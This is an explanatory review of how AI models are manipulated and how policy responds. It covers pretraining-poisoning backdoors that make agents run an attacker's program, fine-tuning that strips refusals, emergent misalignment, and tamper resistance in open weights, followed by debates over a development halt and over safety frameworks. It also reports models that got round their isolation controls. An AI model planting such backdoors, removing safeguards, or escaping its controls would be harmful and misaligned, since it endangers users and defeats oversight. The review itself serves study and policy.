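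Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's program on the user's machine. When the trigger was ordinary-looking text that might appear in a user's request, the attack worked on 13.1 percent of prompts for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9 percent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 percent at 4 billion. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command to run the program, and they scored about as well as clean ones on ability tests.

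A prompt counts as a success in these rates if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries, so a success rate as low as 8 percent per try could produce the 92.7 percent figure. That is still alarming for an agent that meets the trigger many times a day. The attack was much weaker, at 10.5 percent for the largest model, when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it.

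The two studies may not conflict. Post-training includes many ordinary questions and answers, which could return a model's opinion of Boeing to normal, but it includes no examples of the trigger, so it doesn't correct the backdoor.

The dangerous backdoor also required far more poisoned text than the gibberish one. Hu and colleagues used about half a million documents at the 0.1 percent level. When they cut this to 2,500, about as much text as the 250 longer documents in the gibberish experiment, the rare-string trigger worked on only 1.4 percent of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and they didn't try the ordinary-looking trigger at that level. Still, it is a reason not to assume that 250 documents are enough to create a dangerous backdoor. Hu and colleagues expect the leading models to be at least as vulnerable as their largest one, but they couldn't afford to test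 this.

### Why a little more training removes refusals

Removing a model's refusals takes few training examples because the model still has the abilities that the refusals hold back and doesn't have to learn anything new about the dangerous subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues that describes what fine-tuning typically adds as a thin "wrapper". This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that refusal training is shallow.

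In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For every model, at least one attack raised this score above 0.74 while the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge. The second measure is important because careless retraining can make a model comply with harmful requests but leave it too damaged to be useful. In a smaller trial, 64 harmful examples were enough to raise the score of a 70-billion-parameter model to 0.93.

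Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens refusals, though less than deliberate attacks do. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after deliberate attacks. This is likely because harmless questions are paired only with helpful answers, so the model is never trained to refuse. A company that adapts a model to its own business can therefore weaken the safeguards without meaning to.

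### How narrow training spreads

Fine-tuning can also make a model misbehave in ways that nobody trained it to. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

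*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in the original tests when the training code was secure, or when the user had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. This suggests that the model was responding to what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions as well as to the code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had a stronger effect than training on insecure code, and subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice. Reviewers are also more likely to miss subtle errors.

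Researchers still disagree about why this happens. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes three rival accounts: fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned character already in the model, the model infers an intent or context from the data, or the cause lies in the training process itself. Each account rests on different models and data, so nobody has been able to test them against each other properly.

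Developers can dilute bad examples with good ones, or train on good ones afterwards, but Dubiński and colleagues found that this can hide the resulting misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary helpful conversation. On the usual test questions, fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3 percent when the prompt asked for answers in a format resembling code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

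The fishing trip works like a backdoor trigger, except that nobody chose it. Bad training examples can have this effect whether an attacker planted them or the developer included them by accident, so a tester who finds the misbehaviour may be unable to tell whether it came from manipulation or from plain misalignment.

These percentages should be interpreted with some care. Domingues and colleagues point out that most studies use a few dozen questions or fewer, that the measured rate of misbehaviour depends on the choice of judge and threshold, and that a model damaged by fine-tuning can look like a malicious one. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 data sets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour. Models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in quite different ways.

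### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer rely on its classifiers, recall the model, or screen the data people use to fine-tune it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer also cannot see what people do with their copies. It therefore cannot detect misuse or respond by banning accounts.

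Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to illustrate that a developer cannot recall a model after releasing its weights. In April 2025, after outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. If testers had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, whose weights were being downloaded more than three million times a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but anyone with the old one could have kept using it.

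People modify open-weight models to remove their safeguards. Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically for that purpose, and modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Yet when they wrote, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release. Publishing model weights also has benefits, and much of the research on tampering would have been impossible without it.

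Defences have also improved much less for models whose weights are published. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's testing, Davies describes real progress on some safeguards for hosted models but "much, much less progress" where attackers can change the weights directly.

### Building resistance into the weights

A published model has no outside protection, so any lasting safeguard has to be in its weights. Many researchers have tried to add one after pre-training, either by making refusals harder to remove or by making the model "unlearn" a dangerous subject. They often report that their methods withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack the same methods, the best last only a few hundred updates to the weights. Unlearning can be especially fragile. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management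 Framework* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid leading unlearning methods.

Hossain and colleagues tested seven such defences, and none withstood full-strength attacks. Few made any difference. TAR lowered the worst score of a defended Llama model by 0.12, but the model's result on the knowledge test fell from about 45 to 18 percent. Booster cut the score of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07, but only against an attack that was limited to 64 steps and used 2 percent harmful data.

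O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep the dangerous knowledge out from the start. They removed 8 to 9 percent of all documents from the pre-training data, including biology with possible weapons uses and much harmless biology. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation required. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters, did no better than chance on the harder form of a test about the removed subject, and lost no measurable ability elsewhere. They withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what earlier defences had survived.

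Even that much retraining is not much of an obstacle for a determined attacker. It took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps of such training may cost only tens of dollars. If filtering does stop attackers, it may be because they can't easily assemble the right training data.

A filtered model can also use dangerous knowledge supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding a second defence, which scrambles a model's processing of the subject, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find such a passage, a person could too, so the model may add little.

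According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work for whole scientific fields but to fail for general tendencies such as toxicity. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. They also cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss.

More recently, researchers have tried to filter more precisely. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens, because unwanted passages often appear in documents that are otherwise worth keeping. *DETER* (2026) cites evidence that this kind of filtering becomes more effective as models grow, but tests a different approach, in which the developer keeps the dangerous text and uses it at intervals during pre-training to suppress the subject, in the hope of making the model harder to retrain later.

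*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason not to treat filtering as a guarantee. It proves that if a developer removes every harmful document, the weights carry no information about those particular documents (the mutual information is zero), but argues that this does not settle how quickly the model could learn the material later. Harmless biology may prepare a model to learn the harmful kind. Different sets of weights can also produce the same answers but learn at different speeds. The paper reports rewriting the weights of O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model without changing its answers, after which it recovered more slowly under retraining than the filtered model. The number of retraining steps a model withstands therefore depends partly on which of these equivalent sets of weights it has, and an attacker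 can change that.

### Which decisions have to come before training or release

A developer has to choose its data filters before pre-training. If it discovers afterwards that the model contains too much dangerous knowledge for its weights to be published safely, it can keep them private or train again from scratch. Graf and colleagues warn that removing poisoning may also require complete retraining. These are good reasons to delay a training run until someone has checked the data, but weaker reasons for a general halt, because a developer that hosts a poisoned model can still limit the damage. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, which works whatever triggers the poisoned behavior.

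The case for restraint is stronger when a model's weights are published, because the model is then very easy to manipulate and most lesser measures stop working. The decision to withhold a model then depends mainly on how much harm it could do if it refused nothing, and on whether withholding it would help when others may publish something similar within months. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages, so that the developer can watch how people use a hosted version before publishing the weights, which can't be undone.

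None of this requires a developer to stop training if it can keep the weights private. But a thief who copies the weights can remove the model's refusals as easily as someone who downloads them, so the case for halting development of the most dangerous models depends partly on how well developers can protect their weights.

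## The case for halting development until systems can be shown to resist manipulation

Some researchers and campaigners want developers to stop training more capable models until someone can show that the models are safe. They cite jailbreaks as evidence that developers do not control the models they have already built. However, most of them worry more about misalignment, and the two worries support different conclusions.

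### The calls for a halt

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on AI safety, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but the leading companies carried on training. The signatories objected to a race to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". They wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write protocols that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that people could keep using systems already on the market.

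In October 2025 the institute went much further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task. Under its Statement on Superintelligence, announced in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban would last until most scientists agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the project. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that five Nobel laureates are among them.

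Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. Soares repeated this argument in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (September 2026). He added that a weaker view, that rushing to superintelligence carries a 10 percent or greater risk of extinction, had "gone mainstream" among AI researchers.

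The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants a worldwide pause on training the most powerful general models. Mills (2026) reports in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that the group drew around 1,000 people to a rally in November 2026.

Several newer appeals cite the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), a petition to the EU, asks that companies prove their most powerful systems safe "before they can build or release them". In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill in September to ban superintelligence permanently. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports Sanders's view that letting the companies carry on would be "irresponsible" if their own leaders admit to losing control.

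### The argument from manipulability

What these advocates write about control, jailbreaks and proof fits together into an argument in five steps, although none of them rests the case for a halt on it alone:

1. If a stranger can rewrite how a system behaves, its developer does not control it.
2. Researchers have worked on this weakness for more than a decade and have not removed it.
3. Models' abilities grow faster than their resistance.
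4. Once a system is capable enough, a single failure could be catastrophic.
5. So anyone who wants to build a more capable system should first have to show that it is safe.

MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* states, "With just a few words, all AIs to date can be 'jailbroken'", and adds that people often find these exploits within hours of a model's release. UK AISI's tests support the claim that every system has had a jailbreak, but "a few words" is an exaggeration, since one of those jailbreaks took an expert more than seven hours. Developers have more control over a model that only skilled attackers can jailbreak than over one that anyone can jailbreak.

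This weakness has been known since 2013, when researchers reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel a photograph. Nobody has found a complete defence, which suggests that the cause lies in how neural networks learn and that one company probably can't fix it by being more careful. Lists of known jailbreaks may also understate the problem. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) reports that some people keep new jailbreaks secret so that companies won't block them.

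The claim that AI systems' abilities grow faster than their resistance to manipulation is the most doubtful of the five. Wei and colleagues predicted this in 2023, and it looks right for open-weight models. But UK AISI's experts needed far longer to jailbreak one model for biological misuse than another released six months earlier, so resistance can evidently improve quickly while abilities are also growing.

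Advocates disagree with the most extreme form of the fourth step, at least when manipulation is the cause. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) write that "humanity can probably survive" large cyberattacks, new biological weapons and other dangers from AI used as a tool. In their view, the irreversible catastrophe is an AI that disempowers people of its own accord.

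A disaster that humanity survives could still be bad enough to justify a halt. Scher and colleagues argue that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may favour the attacker permanently. Others may favour the attacker for a while. Defenders might eventually secure all critical computer systems, but AI able to attack those systems will probably arrive before they finish. During that period, one successful jailbreak of a model capable of such attacks could do a great deal of damage.

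### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof usually falls on whoever wants to stop something. The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" places it instead on those who want to develop powerful AI. It calls for confidence that a system's effects will be positive and its risks manageable, and for that confidence to grow "with the magnitude of a system's potential effects".

A little arithmetic shows why the required confidence should grow. Suppose a system would bring a benefit B, and would with probability p cause a loss L. On average it is worth building only if pL is less than B, which means that

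p < B / L

A developer needs to be 90 percent sure of avoiding a possible loss ten times the benefit, and 99.9 percent sure if the loss is a thousand times the benefit. Nobody can currently give a figure like that for a system more capable than any that exists, so advocates conclude that nobody should build one. Scher and colleagues add that governments impose strict precautions, in the nuclear industry and elsewhere, against risks hundreds of times less likely than a 10 percent chance of extinction. Casar similarly told reporters that letting companies set their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry".

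The same arithmetic applies to a halt, which has drawbacks of its own. Scher and colleagues list several, including the loss of useful AI, the end of the US lead and new opportunities for authoritarian governments. They think the risk of extinction outweighs all of these. The comparison is much closer for someone who expects manipulation to cause serious but limited harm, because L is then smaller.

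Testers also can't prove that a model resists manipulation by failing to jailbreak it, however many times they try, although one success proves that it can be manipulated. If 3,000 attempts drawn at random from some set all fail, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 0.1 percent of attempts in that set would succeed. But attackers look for whatever the testers missed instead of drawing attempts at random.

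Goertzel, in *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren't a Thing*, objects on these grounds to any demand for a model that nobody can jailbreak, and says developers can only push the risk as low as possible and keep it there as people attack. Willison quotes an Axios report that also concedes perfect resistance "may be impossible". If they are right, a halt until models resist all manipulation would never end. "Beyond a reasonable doubt" is a more achievable standard, but the letter does not say how much resistance would meet it.

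### How much of the case rests on manipulation

Scher and colleagues at MIRI write that a halt is "primarily motivated by concerns about misalignment and AI takeover", and they use jailbreaks as indirect evidence for those concerns. They argue that stopping jailbreaks should be far easier than aligning a superintelligence, so developers who can't stop jailbreaks are unlikely to solve alignment in time.

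This does not obviously follow. To resist jailbreaks, a model has to behave well on the worst input a determined person can find. A model can fail that test and still behave well for nearly everyone who isn't trying to break it, as most current models do. The inference is more convincing for a superintelligence, which would face situations unlike anything in its training and might cause a permanent disaster with a single lapse. Its developer would need good behaviour even in the worst case, and jailbreaks show that nobody knows how to guarantee that yet.

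*Stop!* (Ralston, 2026) also relies on misalignment. It appeals to laboratories not to build AI that rapidly improves itself, and cites models that got round the controls meant to isolate them and attacked outside systems. WeMove Europe cites a similar break-in by Meta's AI. These incidents are evidence about whether models can be controlled, but they don't show that a stranger can take control of one. The 2023 letter and the 2025 Statement ask for control without specifying what threatens it, so people worried about either misalignment or manipulation could sign them.

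The Sanders–Casar bill would ban systems with certain "precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and the capacity to deceive humans or modify themselves. Its definition of superintelligence includes any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the prohibited abilities, according to the summary *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from Sanders's office. A company therefore could not escape the ban just by training a model to hide what it can do.

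PauseAI's conditions depend on the risk of manipulation more than one would expect from its rhetoric. It would let a company deploy a model only if "no dangerous capabilities are present". A model with a dangerous capability would fail this test even if its safeguards were excellent, which makes sense only if someone will eventually get past them. PauseAI would allow training only if developers can guarantee safety, and it accepts that they may never be able to.

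### What a halt would forbid, and what would end it

The most direct proposal is to ban AI above a certain level of ability. The Statement would lift its ban on superintelligence once scientists agreed and the public consented. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence with no end date and pause other advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that violators could face up to 20 years in prison and that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress.

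Banning an ability is difficult because developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it. The bill would partly address this by making companies submit plans to the department before they start development.

A cap on computing power avoids the problem, because a developer can estimate in advance how many arithmetic operations a training run will take. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. These limits are low, since training OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. PauseAI sets its limit at 10²⁵, but would also count a model as too powerful if it had more than a trillion parameters or seemed likely to exceed a set level of ability.

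Better algorithms would gradually undermine any fixed cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall about fivefold in a year and a half, enough for a developer to match gpt-oss-120b within the cap. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that makes general models more capable, though they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea.

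A cap on training compute would do almost nothing to stop people tampering with existing models. O'Brien and colleagues' most extensive retraining of a model built on filtered data took 17 hours on two chips. Even if both were Nvidia H100s running at full speed, that would be about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 1 percent of the level at which monitoring would begin.

Advocates propose an international treaty with inspections to enforce a cap everywhere. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the US alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and propose that the two countries lead a coalition. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives a detailed version. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into sites open to inspectors.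 A new agency could order a pause in any training run that showed worrying abilities or behaviour. Its director could change the computing limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it.

Scher and colleagues think such a halt could last decades. Their suggested conditions for lifting it include an alignment research field with years of success behind it, agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a single development project under worldwide monitoring. Only the controls on misuse and proliferation bear directly on manipulation, so a company that made its models almost impossible to jailbreak would meet only a small part of the requirement.

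The Existential Risk Observatory, in *New AI safety treaty paper out*, proposes a treaty that would pause development only if government AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. This would require less of governments today, but it depends on the institutes recognising the danger in time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their own treaty does not exist, and Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

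### Stopping training or only stopping release

Jailbreaking a model requires being able to send it requests, so if the danger is that strangers will manipulate it, the obvious remedy is to restrict who can use it. A company can do that without stopping the model's training. Most advocates of a halt do not ask for even this restriction on today's models. The 2023 letter left released systems in use, and Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to "current, safe AI applications", although they also say that current models are easy to jailbreak. They evidently regard manipulability as tolerable when the model isn't very dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" but grants that safeguards solve most of the problems in practice for today's systems.

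Advocates reasonably reply that a model withheld from the public can still do harm. Companies use new models internally, sometimes for months, as agents that write code and run experiments. An employee might misuse one, and an outsider could manipulate an agent through a web page or software package that it reads. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, partly because once one exists, governments would have to control how people run it as well as what they train. They consider that more invasive. They also doubt that developers can stop just short of a dangerous model, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear.

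The weights might also leak, and a stolen model is as easy to manipulate as an open-weight one. A developer can avoid this risk by not training the model. The need to secure weights was one of Anthropic's main reasons for delaying its next training run.

These replies show that restricting release may not be enough, but they support a narrower halt than most advocates want. A developer that can't protect its weights or limit what its internal agents can reach has a strong reason not to train a much more dangerous model. Once it can do both, outsiders have few ways left to manipulate the model, even if it is still easy to jailbreak. Protecting the weights may take months of work if the threat is a criminal gang, and far longer if it is a determined state. An advocate who wants the halt to continue once both protections are in place has to argue from what the model might do without being manipulated.

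## The case for tying release and training to the strength of the safeguards

A developer can take a middle course between halting and carrying on regardless by training and releasing each model only as far as its safeguards allow. A weak model would need little protection, a dangerous one would need a great deal, and a model that nobody could protect well enough would stay unreleased or untrained. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all accept some version of this. The disputes are over who judges the safeguards, and whether inadequate safeguards should stop training or only release.

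### Amodei's two essays

Amodei asked for stronger rules as 2026 went on. In January he wrote that transparency legislation was the place to start. Shakeel Hashim objected in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* that this was far too timid for someone also warning of catastrophe. By June Amodei wanted mandatory testing, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports.

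In the September essay Amodei called for slower progress but said he did not mean a halt to training. Companies would take the time they need to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He proposed three steps. Each company would give evaluators roughly the access an employee has, as some banks do with their supervisors. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. Democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step, which is the only one a company can take alone.

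Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like learning human psychology from "experiments on bacteria". Current models can do both, and researchers can now study these behaviors directly. He believes even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

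This is plausible for misalignment but much less so for manipulation. Wei and colleagues developed their explanations of jailbreaks, which are still current, by studying models from early 2023, so researchers studying jailbreaks during a six-month pause would have had plenty to work on.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the main parts of a law that Amodei outlined in November. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block its release, its internal use or its training. A defined administrative process would guard against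 arbitrary or secret decisions. The outline also includes embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself without human involvement and how fast the whole industry advances.

In the newsletter essay *AI*, Parekh (2026) describes the result as close to "a license to train". Parekh also reports that in September Amodei had considered two ways to pace the industry: capping the computing used for capabilities research, or blocking models that reach a threshold of ability without matching safety and security. He now prefers the thresholds because they reward developers for making models safer. A cap on computing, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, treats careful and careless developers alike.

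This case assumes that good safeguards are possible. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that competent work and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If Amodei is wrong about some future model, strict thresholds would still halt development, because no developer could meet them. The conditional position differs from the case for a halt mainly in who has to be convinced and when.

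### The employees' letter and OpenAI's position

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later, Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

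The signers were a small share of the workforce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an early count of 9.8 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its DeepMind laboratory, though senior people signed at a higher rate. The signers asked for the means to slow down in case that becomes necessary, which was less than the headlines implied. People who favour a halt and people who favour conditions could both support that request.

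OpenAI set out its own position in *People must remain in control of the future* on November 30, a few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to build AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would loosen as safety methods improve, and that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

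OpenAI suggests measuring progress between thresholds by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A developer could use this score to decide when to stop and check its safeguards, but not to judge whether they work, because a model can get better at predicting text without becoming any harder to jailbreak. Altman and Brockman also don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the statement, concludes that it amounts to saying "there are no limits". That seems too harsh on the principle, but the statement does give outsiders nothing to enforce.

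### What the companies' own rules require

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic already have written rules that link what a model can do to the safeguards it needs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels". Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026.

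| Rules | Examples of abilities that trigger them | What the safeguards must do | What a failure stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, High | Helping people with basic technical training to make known biological or chemical weapons | Sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | The same, during development as well as after release | Release and further development |
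| Google DeepMind | Giving enough help with weapons or cyberattacks to add severe expected harm | Support a safety case that the company's reviewers accept | Release, and in some cases large-scale internal use |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Helping people with basic technical training to make known biological or chemical weapons | Withstand persistent attempts at misuse | No automatic bar on training; the company judges the overall risk |

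OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. To find out whether a model has reached a capability threshold, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses requests. The result shows what an attacker could do with the model after getting past its refusals, and a separate report covers how hard it would be to get past them. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people may later find better ways to draw them out.

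Resistance to jailbreaks is only one of the arguments OpenAI accepts for safeguards against malicious users. A developer can also argue that monitoring will catch these users before they do unacceptable harm, or that it has given access only to people who won't try to do harm. So an easily manipulated model could meet OpenAI's standard if the company offered it only to a few trusted users and monitored them closely. PauseAI's rule would not allow this, because it forbids releasing any model with a dangerous capability.

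The rules for training and release differ because a thief can copy an unreleased model's weights, but users cannot send it requests. At the High threshold, OpenAI therefore requires security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. At the Critical threshold, its framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The halt could be short because OpenAI sets that standard itself.

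In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* identified Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level, for cybersecurity. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), in August it was still preparing the new version and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Monitoring the models in development takes substantial computing power, equal to about 20 percent of what the monitored work uses.

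OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published at the end of September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but the company calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that anyone can yet make safety cases as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody designed.

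### Why Anthropic dropped its bar on training

Anthropic once made the strictest commitment of the three. Its original 2023 policy barred it from training models beyond a given level of ability unless it already had adequate safety measures for them. It removed this categorical bar in February 2026.

The company's reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors continued. Anthropic added in the new policy that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on leading models. In place of the bar, Anthropic promised to publish safety goals and regular risk reports. It also said it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

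Chris Painter of METR took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what models can do. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that triggers alarm. Losing fixed thresholds is serious, because they force a company to decide in advance what would make it stop, when it has less money at stake.

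Nine months later Amodei called for the government to have the power to block training across the industry. This fits the reason Anthropic gave in February, since a rule that binds every company would not leave the careful ones behind. But until such a law exists, no outside body can hold Anthropic to its old promise, which the company has already given up. Anthropic has voluntarily delayed training its next model, which shows that it will sometimes wait without being required to. Lotz quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

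### How a safety case against misuse works

A rule that depends on safeguards needs some way to turn the results of safeguard testing into a decision. Clymer and colleagues, in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), worked through one for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help people do serious harm if it had no safeguards. The argument runs roughly as follows:

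1. The developer decides how much expected harm it will accept, and establishes that the assistant without safeguards would exceed it.
2. It hires testers to play the part of people misusing the assistant. They try to get harmful help from the complete system, and the developer records how much effort they need.
3. It puts that effort into a mathematical model of attackers. Some people who would have used an unprotected assistant will give up, and others will have less time left for the rest of their plan.
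4. The model gives an estimate of the remaining harm, which the developer compares with the level it decided to accept.
5. After release, the developer keeps testing and updates the estimate. If someone finds an easier way in, it repairs the safeguards or restricts access before the added risk builds up.

This makes the developer's assumptions visible, so a critic can dispute a particular number. It is also more useful than reporting whether testers found a jailbreak, because they nearly always find one eventually. The argument allows for that, since it depends on how many would-be attackers the effort of finding a jailbreak deters and how much the assistant still helps the rest.

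The last step makes approval revocable. A safety case written at release describes only the attacks known at the time, and attackers keep looking for new ones.

### Power and manipulability in one sum

A simplified formula shows how the pieces fit together:

yearly harm = attempts × chance of getting past the safeguards × added chance of success × damage

An attempt here means one person's whole effort to cause a disaster, which may include thousands of prompts. Uplift is how much the model increases the attacker's chance of success compared with working without it.

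The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to use a model for some kind of attack. The safeguards let 2 percent of them through, the model raises each one's chance of success by half a percentage point, and a successful attack does $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.005 × $10 billion = $1 billion a year

Now suppose a new model increases the added chance of success fivefold, to 2.5 percentage points. With the same safeguards, the expected harm is $5 billion a year. To keep it at $1 billion, the developer has to cut the share of attackers who get through from 2 percent to 0.4 percent.

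The risk is therefore the product of how powerful a model is and how easily it can be manipulated. A developer can lower the risk by making the model less helpful to attackers or harder to manipulate, and judging whether the model is safe enough requires considering both factors.

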